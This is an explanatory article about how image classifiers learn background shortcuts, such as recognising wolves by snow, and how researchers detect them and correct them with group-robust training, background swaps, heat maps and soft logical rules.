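# Correcting background shortcuts in image classifiers with soft logical rules

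## Why a classifier learns snow instead of wolf

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as wolf and husky. Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers supply correctly labeled photographs rather than a description of a wolf, and an algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. If most of the wolves in those photographs stand on snow, the network can match the labels by detecting snow.

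When a classifier identifies wolves by the snow around them, researchers call the snow a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label true. The correlation between snow and the label is spurious, and it may not hold in pictures from elsewhere. One remedy is to add knowledge to training as logical rules, for example that a wolf has a muzzle, or that snow must not affect the decision. The rules are usually soft, which means that training discourages violations without forbidding them.

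### Average error

Training searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output. The loss $\ell$ grows as the output moves away from the label. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for how the network arrives at its output, so any feature that predicts the label can reduce the loss. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the network receives only images and labels, with no description of what defines each class.

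Suppose the training set has 1,000 wolves and 1,000 huskies, with 95% of the wolves on snow and 95% of the huskies on grass. A classifier that detects snow and nothing else then gives these results:

| Group | Images | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves on snow | 950 | wolf | 100% |
| Wolves on grass | 50 | husky | 0% |
| Huskies on grass | 950 | husky | 100% |
| Huskies on snow | 50 | wolf | 0% |

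A classifier that relies only on snow gets 1,900 of 2,000 pictures right, or 95%, and fails on every picture in the two mismatched groups. Testing it on new photographs from the same collection will not reveal the fault, because the groups will appear in the same proportions and the score will again be about 95%.

The loss behaves similarly. For two classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. A network that doesn't use the picture and gives each class a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. One that uses only the background, and gives 95% to the class that goes with it, has an average loss of 0.20. The background cue therefore removes about 70% of the loss before the network has used anything about the animal. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 100 mismatched photographs, and the network can reduce it either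 by learning to recognise the animal or by memorising those photographs.

Worst-group accuracy reveals the failure. It is the lowest accuracy across groups of test images split by class and background. For the snow detector, it is 0%. A classifier with 90% accuracy in every group would have a lower average than the snow detector, but it would be far more useful for recognizing wolves in scenes without snow.

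Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and for classifying habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the animal the spurious one. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. More careful sampling can remove the signature, but it helps less with a correlation that holds in nature.

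### The Waterbirds benchmark

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the background. They cut birds out of photographs from one existing collection and pasted them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure.

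They then trained ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on other pictures, in two ways. One minimised the average loss. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimised the loss on whichever group had the highest loss at the time.

| What training minimised | Passes through the data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 93.8% | 6.7% |
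| Average loss | 300 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group loss | 1 | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Worst-group loss | 300 | 97.4% | 76.9% |

After one pass through the training data with the average loss, the network is close to a pure background detector, which would score 95% on average and 0% in its worst group. After 300 passes, it labels every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassifies four in ten test images in its worst group. It has fitted the exceptions without reliably learning from them what a waterbird looks like on land.

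The comparison between the first and third rows is the most informative because they use the same network and pictures and differ only in the objective. Averaging is therefore a large part of the cause. However, group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training image. It also loses some of its advantage in long training, because once the network fits every image, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero.

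Some labels in the Waterbirds benchmark are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known error that labels three species of landbird as "waterbird", which distorts worst-group figures somewhat. The benchmark also has more landbirds than waterbirds, but classifiers can learn to rely on backgrounds even when classes are the same size. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against various backgrounds, has the same number of images in every class, yet ordinary training on it produced a classifier that often mistook dachshunds for labradors. The dachshunds in the test set stood on snow, which was the most common background for labradors in training.

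### The husky and wolf experiment

The wolf-on-snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by marking the patches of the picture that counted most towards it. The paper tested whether people who see such explanations can tell that a classifier is bad, so the experiment required a bad classifier.

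"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier deliberately trained to rely on snow. Its 20 training photographs were chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs came from the first max-pooling layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained. This layer is near the network's input, where features tend to be edges and patches of colour. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

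The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten test pictures with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right, but mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

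| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for so small a sample. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. More than half of these trained students did not name the snow at first, even though they could see both telltale mistakes.

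Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", but later papers often omit this. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the experiment for the claim that current deep neural networks separate wolves from huskies mainly by snow. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the behaviour to "the trained network", in an article about convolutional networks, which include Inception. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes a neural network with reasonable accuracy that turned out to rely on snow, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists the experiment among popular examples without mentioning that the flaw was deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues may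 have added to the confusion by referring at one point to what "the neural network" was using. The neural network only supplied features, and a logistic regression trained on 20 examples learned to rely on snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, points out the same mistake in a popular article from 2017, while tracing an older tale about a network that supposedly learned the weather instead of tanks.

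The experiment is thus evidence about people and explanations, not about how often classifiers pick up backgrounds by accident. Other classifiers have learned shortcuts that nobody planted. Samek and Müller describe a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition that recognised boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright mark. The mark was common on the horse pictures, and neither organisers nor competitors noticed it for years. In medicine, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recounts how a pneumonia detector relied on hospital-specific markers in X-ray images, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

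### Why training finds the easy feature first

A classifier may learn snow even though a wolf's shape predicts the label better, partly because snow is easier to detect. A feature's usefulness in training depends on how reliably it indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input, which *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) calls predictivity and availability. Snow is a large bright area, while the difference between a wolf and a husky lies in proportions and details that change with every pose. Researchers call the tendency to learn the more easily extracted feature simplicity bias.

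*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a linear model in which one can work out the trade-off by hand. Each example has a label $y$ and a background $a$, both either $+1$ or $-1$, and the two agree with probability $\alpha$. The model sees the true feature with strength $\beta_c$ and the spurious one with strength $\beta_s$. The shortcut takes the lead when

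$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

In the first step of training from zero, the weight on the true feature grows in proportion to that feature's strength, $\beta_c$. The weight on the background grows in proportion to the background's strength, $\beta_s$, times the correlation between background and label, which is $2\alpha-1$ when they agree in a fraction $\alpha$ of images. With 95% agreement the correlation is 0.9, so the background's weight grows faster if the background is more than about 11% stronger than the animal.

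That model represents the animal as a single number, which is as easy to read as the snow. Real recognition requires a network to combine several details, because no single one identifies the animal. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small task with this property. An input is a row of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they agree. Neither entry alone carries any information about the label. The third entry represents the snow and equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. All other entries are noise.

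The network has one hidden layer and is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. In the first phase, both features grow geometrically, but the third entry starts out larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ because it correlates with the label by itself. It soon determines the network's output. By the second phase, the network classifies the majority of examples correctly and with high confidence, so they have almost no further effect on the weights. The XOR feature could have grown from these examples, but without their effect its growth nearly stops. After as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as $d$ increases.

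LaBonte and Muthukumar proved this only for exceptions that become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows ($\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$). A dataset with a fixed 5% of exceptions falls outside the theorem, although the analysis of the first phase still covers it. In simulations with larger shares of exceptions, the snow feature first grew and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the snow feature. For an idealised single neuron, they derived the rate at which the true feature then grows, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so cutting the exceptions to a fifth makes the recovery about three times slower. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that the majority's fading influence can be useful. Once the shortcut can no longer reduce the loss, the exceptions contribute a larger share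 of the gradient, which in capable models can be enough to overcome the bias. The two accounts are compatible, provided there are enough exceptions. The rise from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds would fit such late learning, though memorised training images make it hard to be sure.

The amount of training data also affects which rule a classifier learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending the labels in the shortest possible message, which must contain a description of the rule and a list of corrections. Snow makes a short rule with some corrections, and wolf anatomy makes a long rule with few. If 5% of images are exceptions to the snow rule, its corrections take about 0.29 bits per image. If describing the anatomy took 10,000 bits more than describing snow (a made-up figure), the anatomy rule would give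 a shorter message only after about 35,000 images. The 20 photographs in the husky experiment contained no exceptions, so using anatomy could never have shortened the message. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order the theory predicts. By their account, more data can also lead networks to learn complicated but unreliable cues from the environment.

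Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a two-layer network can learn background features even when they have no correlation with the label. When a neuron that responds mostly to one class is active, it also receives the background of the image, and training strengthens its connections to both the class's own features and the background. Its response therefore changes when the backgrounds change. If this is common in large networks, collecting equal numbers of wolves on snow and on grass would remove the spurious correlation but leave some dependence on the background.

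### Predicates, rules and soft constraints

The labels in all these cases don't record what a wolf consists of or that snow is not part of it. People know this and can express it in logic. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) argues that if logical relationships in a dataset are already known, it makes sense to build them into the network before training.

The basic unit is the predicate, a yes-or-no statement about an image or object. Wolf(x) states that x is a wolf, and muzzle(x) that x has a muzzle. In ordinary logic a predicate is either true or false, while a network gives it a value between 0 and 1. "Not" reverses a statement. "And", "or" and "implies" (written →) join two statements A and B as follows:

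| A | B | A and B | A or B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

An implication A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. Only a wolf without a muzzle therefore violates the rule wolf(x) → muzzle(x). A husky with a muzzle satisfies it, and so does a teapot without one. A classifier that never predicts "wolf" also satisfies it on every picture. The rule is equivalent to "not wolf(x), or muzzle(x)" and to "if x has no muzzle, x is not a wolf". It does not imply that everything with a muzzle is a wolf.

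A hard rule excludes every output that breaks it. This suits arithmetic better than photography. A wolf that walks away from the camera has no visible muzzle, and a hard rule would leave the classifier to choose between denying the wolf and asserting a muzzle that the picture does not show. A soft constraint adds a cost instead:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{label loss} + w \times \text{violation}$$

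The number $w$ sets the strength of the rule. In a simplified version, the violation is 1 if the network classifies the picture as a wolf but detects no muzzle, and 0 otherwise. (Actual training needs a measure that changes smoothly with the network's values, and there are several formulas for that.) If the network gives the retreating wolf a probability of 0.9 for "wolf", lowering it to 0.1 would avoid the penalty but raise the label loss by about 2.2. The total loss is therefore lower with the right answer when $w = 0.5$, but lower with "husky" when $w = 5$. If no labels mark the muzzles, the network can also avoid the penalty without raising the label loss, by increasing the value of muzzle(x) for every picture it classifies as a wolf, whether or not it has detected a muzzle.

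## Finding out whether the classifier uses the background

A rule against snow is worth writing only if the classifier relies on snow. Engineers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a validation set, a share of the collected images that they keep out of training. As with the snow detector's 95%, that figure cannot expose a shortcut that the validation images share, because it is a weighted average over the groups:

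$$A=\sum_g p_g\,a_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the accuracy within that group. If huskies on snow make up 2.5% of the images, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 0% on that group lowers $A$ by only 2.25 percentage points. If the collection contains no huskies on snow, the same drop does not change $A$.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) compared these two situations on Waterbirds. They used CLIP, a network trained on captioned web pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers), and fitted a linear classifier to the image embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% when 95% of the training birds had their usual background and 24.5% when all of them did. A validation set in which every bird had its usual background would contain no waterbirds on land, so it would not reveal the problem.

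### Accuracy by class and background

The most direct test is to label the background of each test image and report every group separately. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives such a breakdown for a CLIP model on Waterbirds:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The classifier is less accurate on each kind of bird when the bird appears against the other kind's usual background, as one would expect if the background shifts the answer toward the kind usually found there. If pictures with water were harder to classify in general, accuracy would be lower on water for both kinds.

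When the backgrounds haven't been labeled, people can look for the shortcut in the classifier's errors. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that displays a class's correctly and incorrectly classified validation images side by side, so that the user can describe what the failures have in common. CLIP then finds the images that match the description, and a score measures how well it separates errors from correct answers. In studies with 26 non-experts, users identified consistent failures within a few minutes, and retraining with their descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by 17.1% on average. The method works only if the validation set includes images that reveal the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land.

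An accuracy gap is harder to interpret in natural photographs, because pictures taken in different places also differ in other ways. Wang et al. (2024) introduced the CounterAnimal dataset in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They compared accuracy on animals in common surroundings and on the same species in unusual ones, such as polar bears on ice and on grass, and used the drop to measure reliance on the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined one CLIP model's errors with heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affected the prediction. The model misclassified 32.1% of the images with common surroundings and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, but they attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

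Those percentages depend on the heat maps being right, but a different test supports the main point. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings and found that two CLIP models kept almost the same gaps, about 10 and 6 points, so the background alone cannot explain them.

### Replacing and removing the background

To separate the background from everything else, researchers keep the object and change what is behind it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, drawn from the much larger ImageNet collection. They made several versions of each test image:

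| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a repeated strip of background | kept |
| Only-FG | kept | black |
| Mixed-Same | kept | from another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | kept | from an image of the next class in the list |

The central measure is the background gap, which is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions have pasted objects, with the same rough edges and leftover traces of the old scene. They differ only in whether the new background fits the class. The results for ResNet-50, the kind of network that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, show why this control is necessary:

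| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary images, yet one depends on backgrounds more than twice as much as the other. Comparing Original directly with Mixed-Rand would also have missed this difference, since accuracy falls by about 20 points for both. For the ImageNet-trained network, most of that fall comes from cutting and pasting. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average and by more than 50 points for some classes. They compared the edited pictures with the originals, so here too editing artefacts may account for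 part of the fall.

Accuracy on backgrounds alone shows how much information they contain about the object's class. Random guessing among nine classes gives 11.1%, while networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50%, even when tested on the original photographs. These scores are slightly inflated because the area covered to hide the object still reveals its size. A network trained on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, got about 23% on the background-only images.

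In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues searched through many backgrounds for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class, so this figure is a worst case. They also estimated that a standard network needs the background for about 35% of test images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed once the object had a random background. Some of those failures may again be due to the pasting.

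A swap test shows that the background matters, but not which feature of it. To identify the feature, one can test the classifier on pictures that contain the suspected feature but no object of the class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes in this way. For each class, they computed the main ways in which the network's internal features vary across the training images, and a person inspected the ten most suspicious ones. This took about 13 hours and, after a second person's check, yielded 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was a bird feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training images of hummingbirds. Four ImageNet networks classified real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Such a shortcut may not lower test accuracy, because a test set may contain few feeders without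 the bird.

### Evidence from recent models

Larger models and bigger training sets have not removed the dependence on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them) and image-text models. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. Instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and mismatched, they ranked objects by their distance from the background's original class. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ in one network is

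$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert},$$

where $u_i$ is the list of final-layer weights for class $i$. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten networks after putting them on a common scale.

Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by about 9–19 percentage points between the most and least similar pairs. Every image in this comparison is a composite, which avoids much of the problem with using originals as the baseline. Accuracy also fell when the distances came from independently trained image networks, but not when they came from word meanings or a hierarchy of concepts. The drop therefore follows visual similarity as classifiers represent it, which need not match a person's idea of an odd scene. In a separate test with the object removed, six representative models still predicted its class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3% of the time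 on average.

Bersch and colleagues also examined one vision transformer and found errors in which many patches indicated the correct object, but the network lost that information when combining the evidence into a final answer. Using the patch information to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed.

Image-text models can classify pictures without further training by choosing the caption that best matches the picture. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models of this kind on UrbanCars, a benchmark where the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears in a city or country scene next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy (83.1% and 83.0%) had worst-group accuracies of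 86.4% and 31.2%, the second of which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

Model size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, with a rank correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.41 for the amount of training data. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.) In matched comparisons, a larger model lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so it is safer to conclude that a larger model doesn't reliably raise or lower it. Size correlated much more strongly with accuracy when both the scene and the second object fitted the car (0.52) than when both conflicted with it (0.16). Larger models may therefore gain accuracy partly by making better use of context.

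Other tests are more favourable to CLIP and to larger models. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP did better. Wang et al. report that more parameters and better data help on CounterAnimal, but they also found that its backgrounds affect CLIP models more than ImageNet classifiers. That comparison may be unfair to CLIP because, according to Agarwal and colleagues, the dataset's easy and hard groups were chosen using CLIP's accuracy. UrbanCars has two misleading cues at once, which may be why model size helps less there. Sarridis and colleagues tested no proprietary models and none above 3.6 billion parameters.

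Fine-tuning a pretrained model, which means training it further for a particular task, can introduce shortcuts of its own. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, devised a way to find them that needs no misclassified examples. They start a linear classifier with the embedding of each class's name as its weights, train it, and check which unrelated concepts the weights have moved towards. For class $k$ and concept $c$, the score is

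$$s_k(c)=w_k^\top M(c)-\min_{k'}w_{k'}^\top M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector and $M(c)$ the embedding of the concept's name. A high score means that the concept favours class $k$ far more than at least one other class. For "fire truck", one such concept was "firemen".

They then generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen, and checked them by hand. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in 100% of the plain pictures and 5.3% of those with firemen. It classified 93.4% of the pictures with firemen as fire trucks, although none contained one. The accuracy of ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fell from 100% to 55.9%. Smaller or less prominent birds in the crowded pictures could explain part of the loss, but not why the CLIP model classified so many pictures as fire trucks.

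Models that describe images or answer questions about them also have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that they may rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous, and so report things that are not in the picture.

### Heat maps

Heat maps can suggest what to test when nobody has a particular shortcut in mind. The simplest kind, a saliency map, measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect the predicted class's score. Grad-CAM does something similar with the network's later features, which gives a coarser but often steadier map. LIME, the method used in the husky experiment, hides patches of the picture and records how the score changes.

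*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests two of these methods with a planted shortcut, a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the top-left corner of every training picture of a car but no picture of a cat. On test pictures with the square, the strongest point of the map fell on it 96% of the time for saliency and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without it, the strongest point still fell on that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. According to the textbook, the maps help only if one knows to check. A bright empty corner looks suspicious, but a bright patch next to a wolf's paws could mean several things.

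In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-ray or dog pictures. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how many changed to the planted class. They classified a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images changed, and as normal if fewer than 10% changed for every signal.

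The heat maps revealed visible signals, such as the tag, when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained it, but they worked less well for the blur. On images without the signal, the methods could not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from normal ones, and the maps sometimes suggested a shortcut in a network that had none. In an accompanying study, 200 people judged whether to recommend a dog classifier for use. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. For those who had been warned, the only method that helped was one that measures a network's response to a concept the user chooses, and it helped only with visible signals.

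This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, but snow is easy to see and name, and many of the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts nobody suspected. Heat maps are still useful for suggesting possible shortcuts, which a background swap can then confirm or reject, but a clean map does not show that the classifier is free of them.

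People also tend to inspect heat maps one picture at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead divides all images into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of different networks with statistical tests. However, combining maps across a dataset assumes that the shortcut affects the same place in every image, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out. This assumption suits a hospital tag in a corner better than a bird feeder, whose position varies between images.

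### Rules extracted from the network

A logical rule needs a named predicate, which a heat map doesn't provide because it only marks a region of the image. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) obtained names by translating a trained network into rules. The network, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, correctly classified 96% of waterbirds on water and 67% of those on land.

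They first trained a small model to read concepts, including backgrounds such as forest, from the network's internal features. They kept only concepts that it could read with at least 70% accuracy on validation data. Next, they trained a series of simple models, called experts, to reproduce the network's answers from those concepts alone. A selector decides which pictures each expert handles. The loss for expert $k$ on one picture is

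$$\ell\big(f^{k-1}(x),\,g^k(c)\big)\;\pi^k(c)\prod_{i<k}\big(1-\pi^i(c)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the picture's list of concept values, $g^k(c)$ is the expert's answer, and $\pi^k(c)$ is the probability that the selector sends the picture to that expert. The product is the probability that no earlier expert has received the picture. The expert's target is $f^{k-1}(x)$, the output of the network left over from the previous round, rather than the true label. The experts therefore learn to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. After each round, the method fits a new network to whatever the expert did not explain, and it repeats the process until the experts cover at least 90% of the pictures.

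Ghosh and colleagues wrote each expert's behaviour as rules in first-order logic, such as the made-up rule "forest(x) and not webbed_feet(x) → landbird(x)". With several experts, different pictures of the same class can have different rules. On a separate task with 200 bird species, one expert recognised some bay-breasted warblers by their grey legs, while another used a solid belly pattern. On Waterbirds, the rule for a waterbird that the network had mistaken for a landbird included "forest". NeSyFOLD, another rule-extraction system, works from a network's filters instead of experts.

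Logic had no part in the repair itself. Ghosh and colleagues inserted metadata normalisation layers into the network and fine-tuned it. Metadata here means recorded information about a picture other than its label, in this case the background concept that the rules had exposed. Within each batch of training images, a regression estimates how much an internal feature varies with the metadata, and the layer subtracts that part. In simplified form,

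$$z_i' = z_i-\hat\beta\,m_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's value for picture $i$, $m_i$ records whether the picture shows a forest, and $\hat\beta$ is the estimated effect. The subtraction is impossible without $m_i$, so someone must first name the shortcut and obtain its value for the training images. Anyone who already knew that forests were the problem could have skipped the rules and gone straight to normalisation.

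Ghosh and colleagues then retrained the concept reader on the repaired network and extracted new rules, none of which mentioned backgrounds. The procedure partly guaranteed this result, because the reader's accuracy on every background concept had fallen below the 70% threshold. The procedure therefore withheld those concepts from the experts, and no rule could have mentioned them. The fall in accuracy is evidence that the features hold less background information, but a weaker influence could remain below the threshold.

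The group accuracies provide a more independent test:

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Network after normalisation | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Experts and remainder extracted from the repaired network | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The repaired network gains about 31 points in its worst group and loses two points on average. In the last row, the worst group scores above the average, which is impossible on a single set of test images, so the row either contains an error or mixes different test images. The repaired network's figures don't have this problem.

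The rules could include "forest" only because it was on the list of concepts from the start. A shortcut that nobody had listed, such as the blurred background in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, could not have appeared in any rule, so the normalisation layers could not have subtracted it.

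## Writing rules that bear on the shortcut

After a background swap confirms that a classifier relies on snow, the next step is to write a rule that will make training correct this. A rule can do so only if the classifier violates it on at least one picture used in training, and many true statements about wolves don't meet this condition. In the rules below, wolf(x) is the classifier's answer on picture x, not what the picture shows, so a wrong answer can violate a rule that is true of every real wolf.

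### Candidate rules for the wolf case

The most obvious rule, wolf(x) → not snow(x), is false because wolves do stand on snow, and it mainly penalises correct answers. In the made-up collection of 1,000 wolves and 1,000 huskies, with 95% of each on their usual background, a perfect classifier would violate the rule on all 950 wolves on snow. The snow detector would violate it on the same 950 pictures and on the 50 huskies on snow, so 95% of its violations are correct answers. A classifier could avoid the penalty by answering "husky" on snow and "wolf" on grass, but it would get only 5% of the pictures right.

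A structure rule links a class to its parts, as in wolf(x) → muzzle(x) and pointed_ears(x). This rule is true except in pictures where the head is hidden. But it cannot separate wolves from huskies, which also have muzzles and pointed ears, so a husky that the classifier mistakes for a wolf satisfies the rule.

Exchanging the two class names throughout a list of rules tests it for this weakness. If the list also contains husky(x) → muzzle(x) and pointed_ears(x), the exchange leaves it unchanged, so the rules don't favor either class. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves a related result for networks that must learn what their concepts mean from the rules. If each concept has a distinct meaning, the rules can determine those meanings only if swapping any two would violate at least one rule. This condition isn't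 sufficient, because rearranging three or more meanings may still satisfy every rule.

A rule that distinguishes wolves from huskies needs to refer to a body part that differs between them. Huskies often carry their tails curled over their backs, while wolves' tails normally hang down. This gives two candidate rules, wolf(x) → hanging_tail(x) and husky(x) → curled_tail(x).

The mutual exclusion rule "not both wolf(x) and husky(x)" is true but doesn't help here, because the snow detector gives one answer per picture and so never violates it. Taxonomy rules such as wolf(x) → canine(x) don't help either, because both animals are canines.

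Such rules can still raise accuracy for other reasons. *Regularizing deep networks with prior knowledge* (Roychowdhury, Diligenti and Gori, 2021) combines class hierarchies from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with hand-written rules such as "a train has wheels". Training with 200 rules on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, lowered the test error of a 32-layer network from 29.5% to 25.8%. Training also applied the rules to the test pictures, without their labels, so some of the gain may come from having those pictures in advance. The error is an average over all test pictures, so it doesn't show whether the network relied less on backgrounds.

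Whether an attribute rule helps correct a shortcut depends on which classes the shortcut confuses. The rule fire_truck(x) → has_wheels(x) does not help with wolves, but the CLIP model that classified pictures of peafowl beside firemen as fire trucks would have violated it on those pictures if no wheels were in view.

### Why a true rule can have no effect

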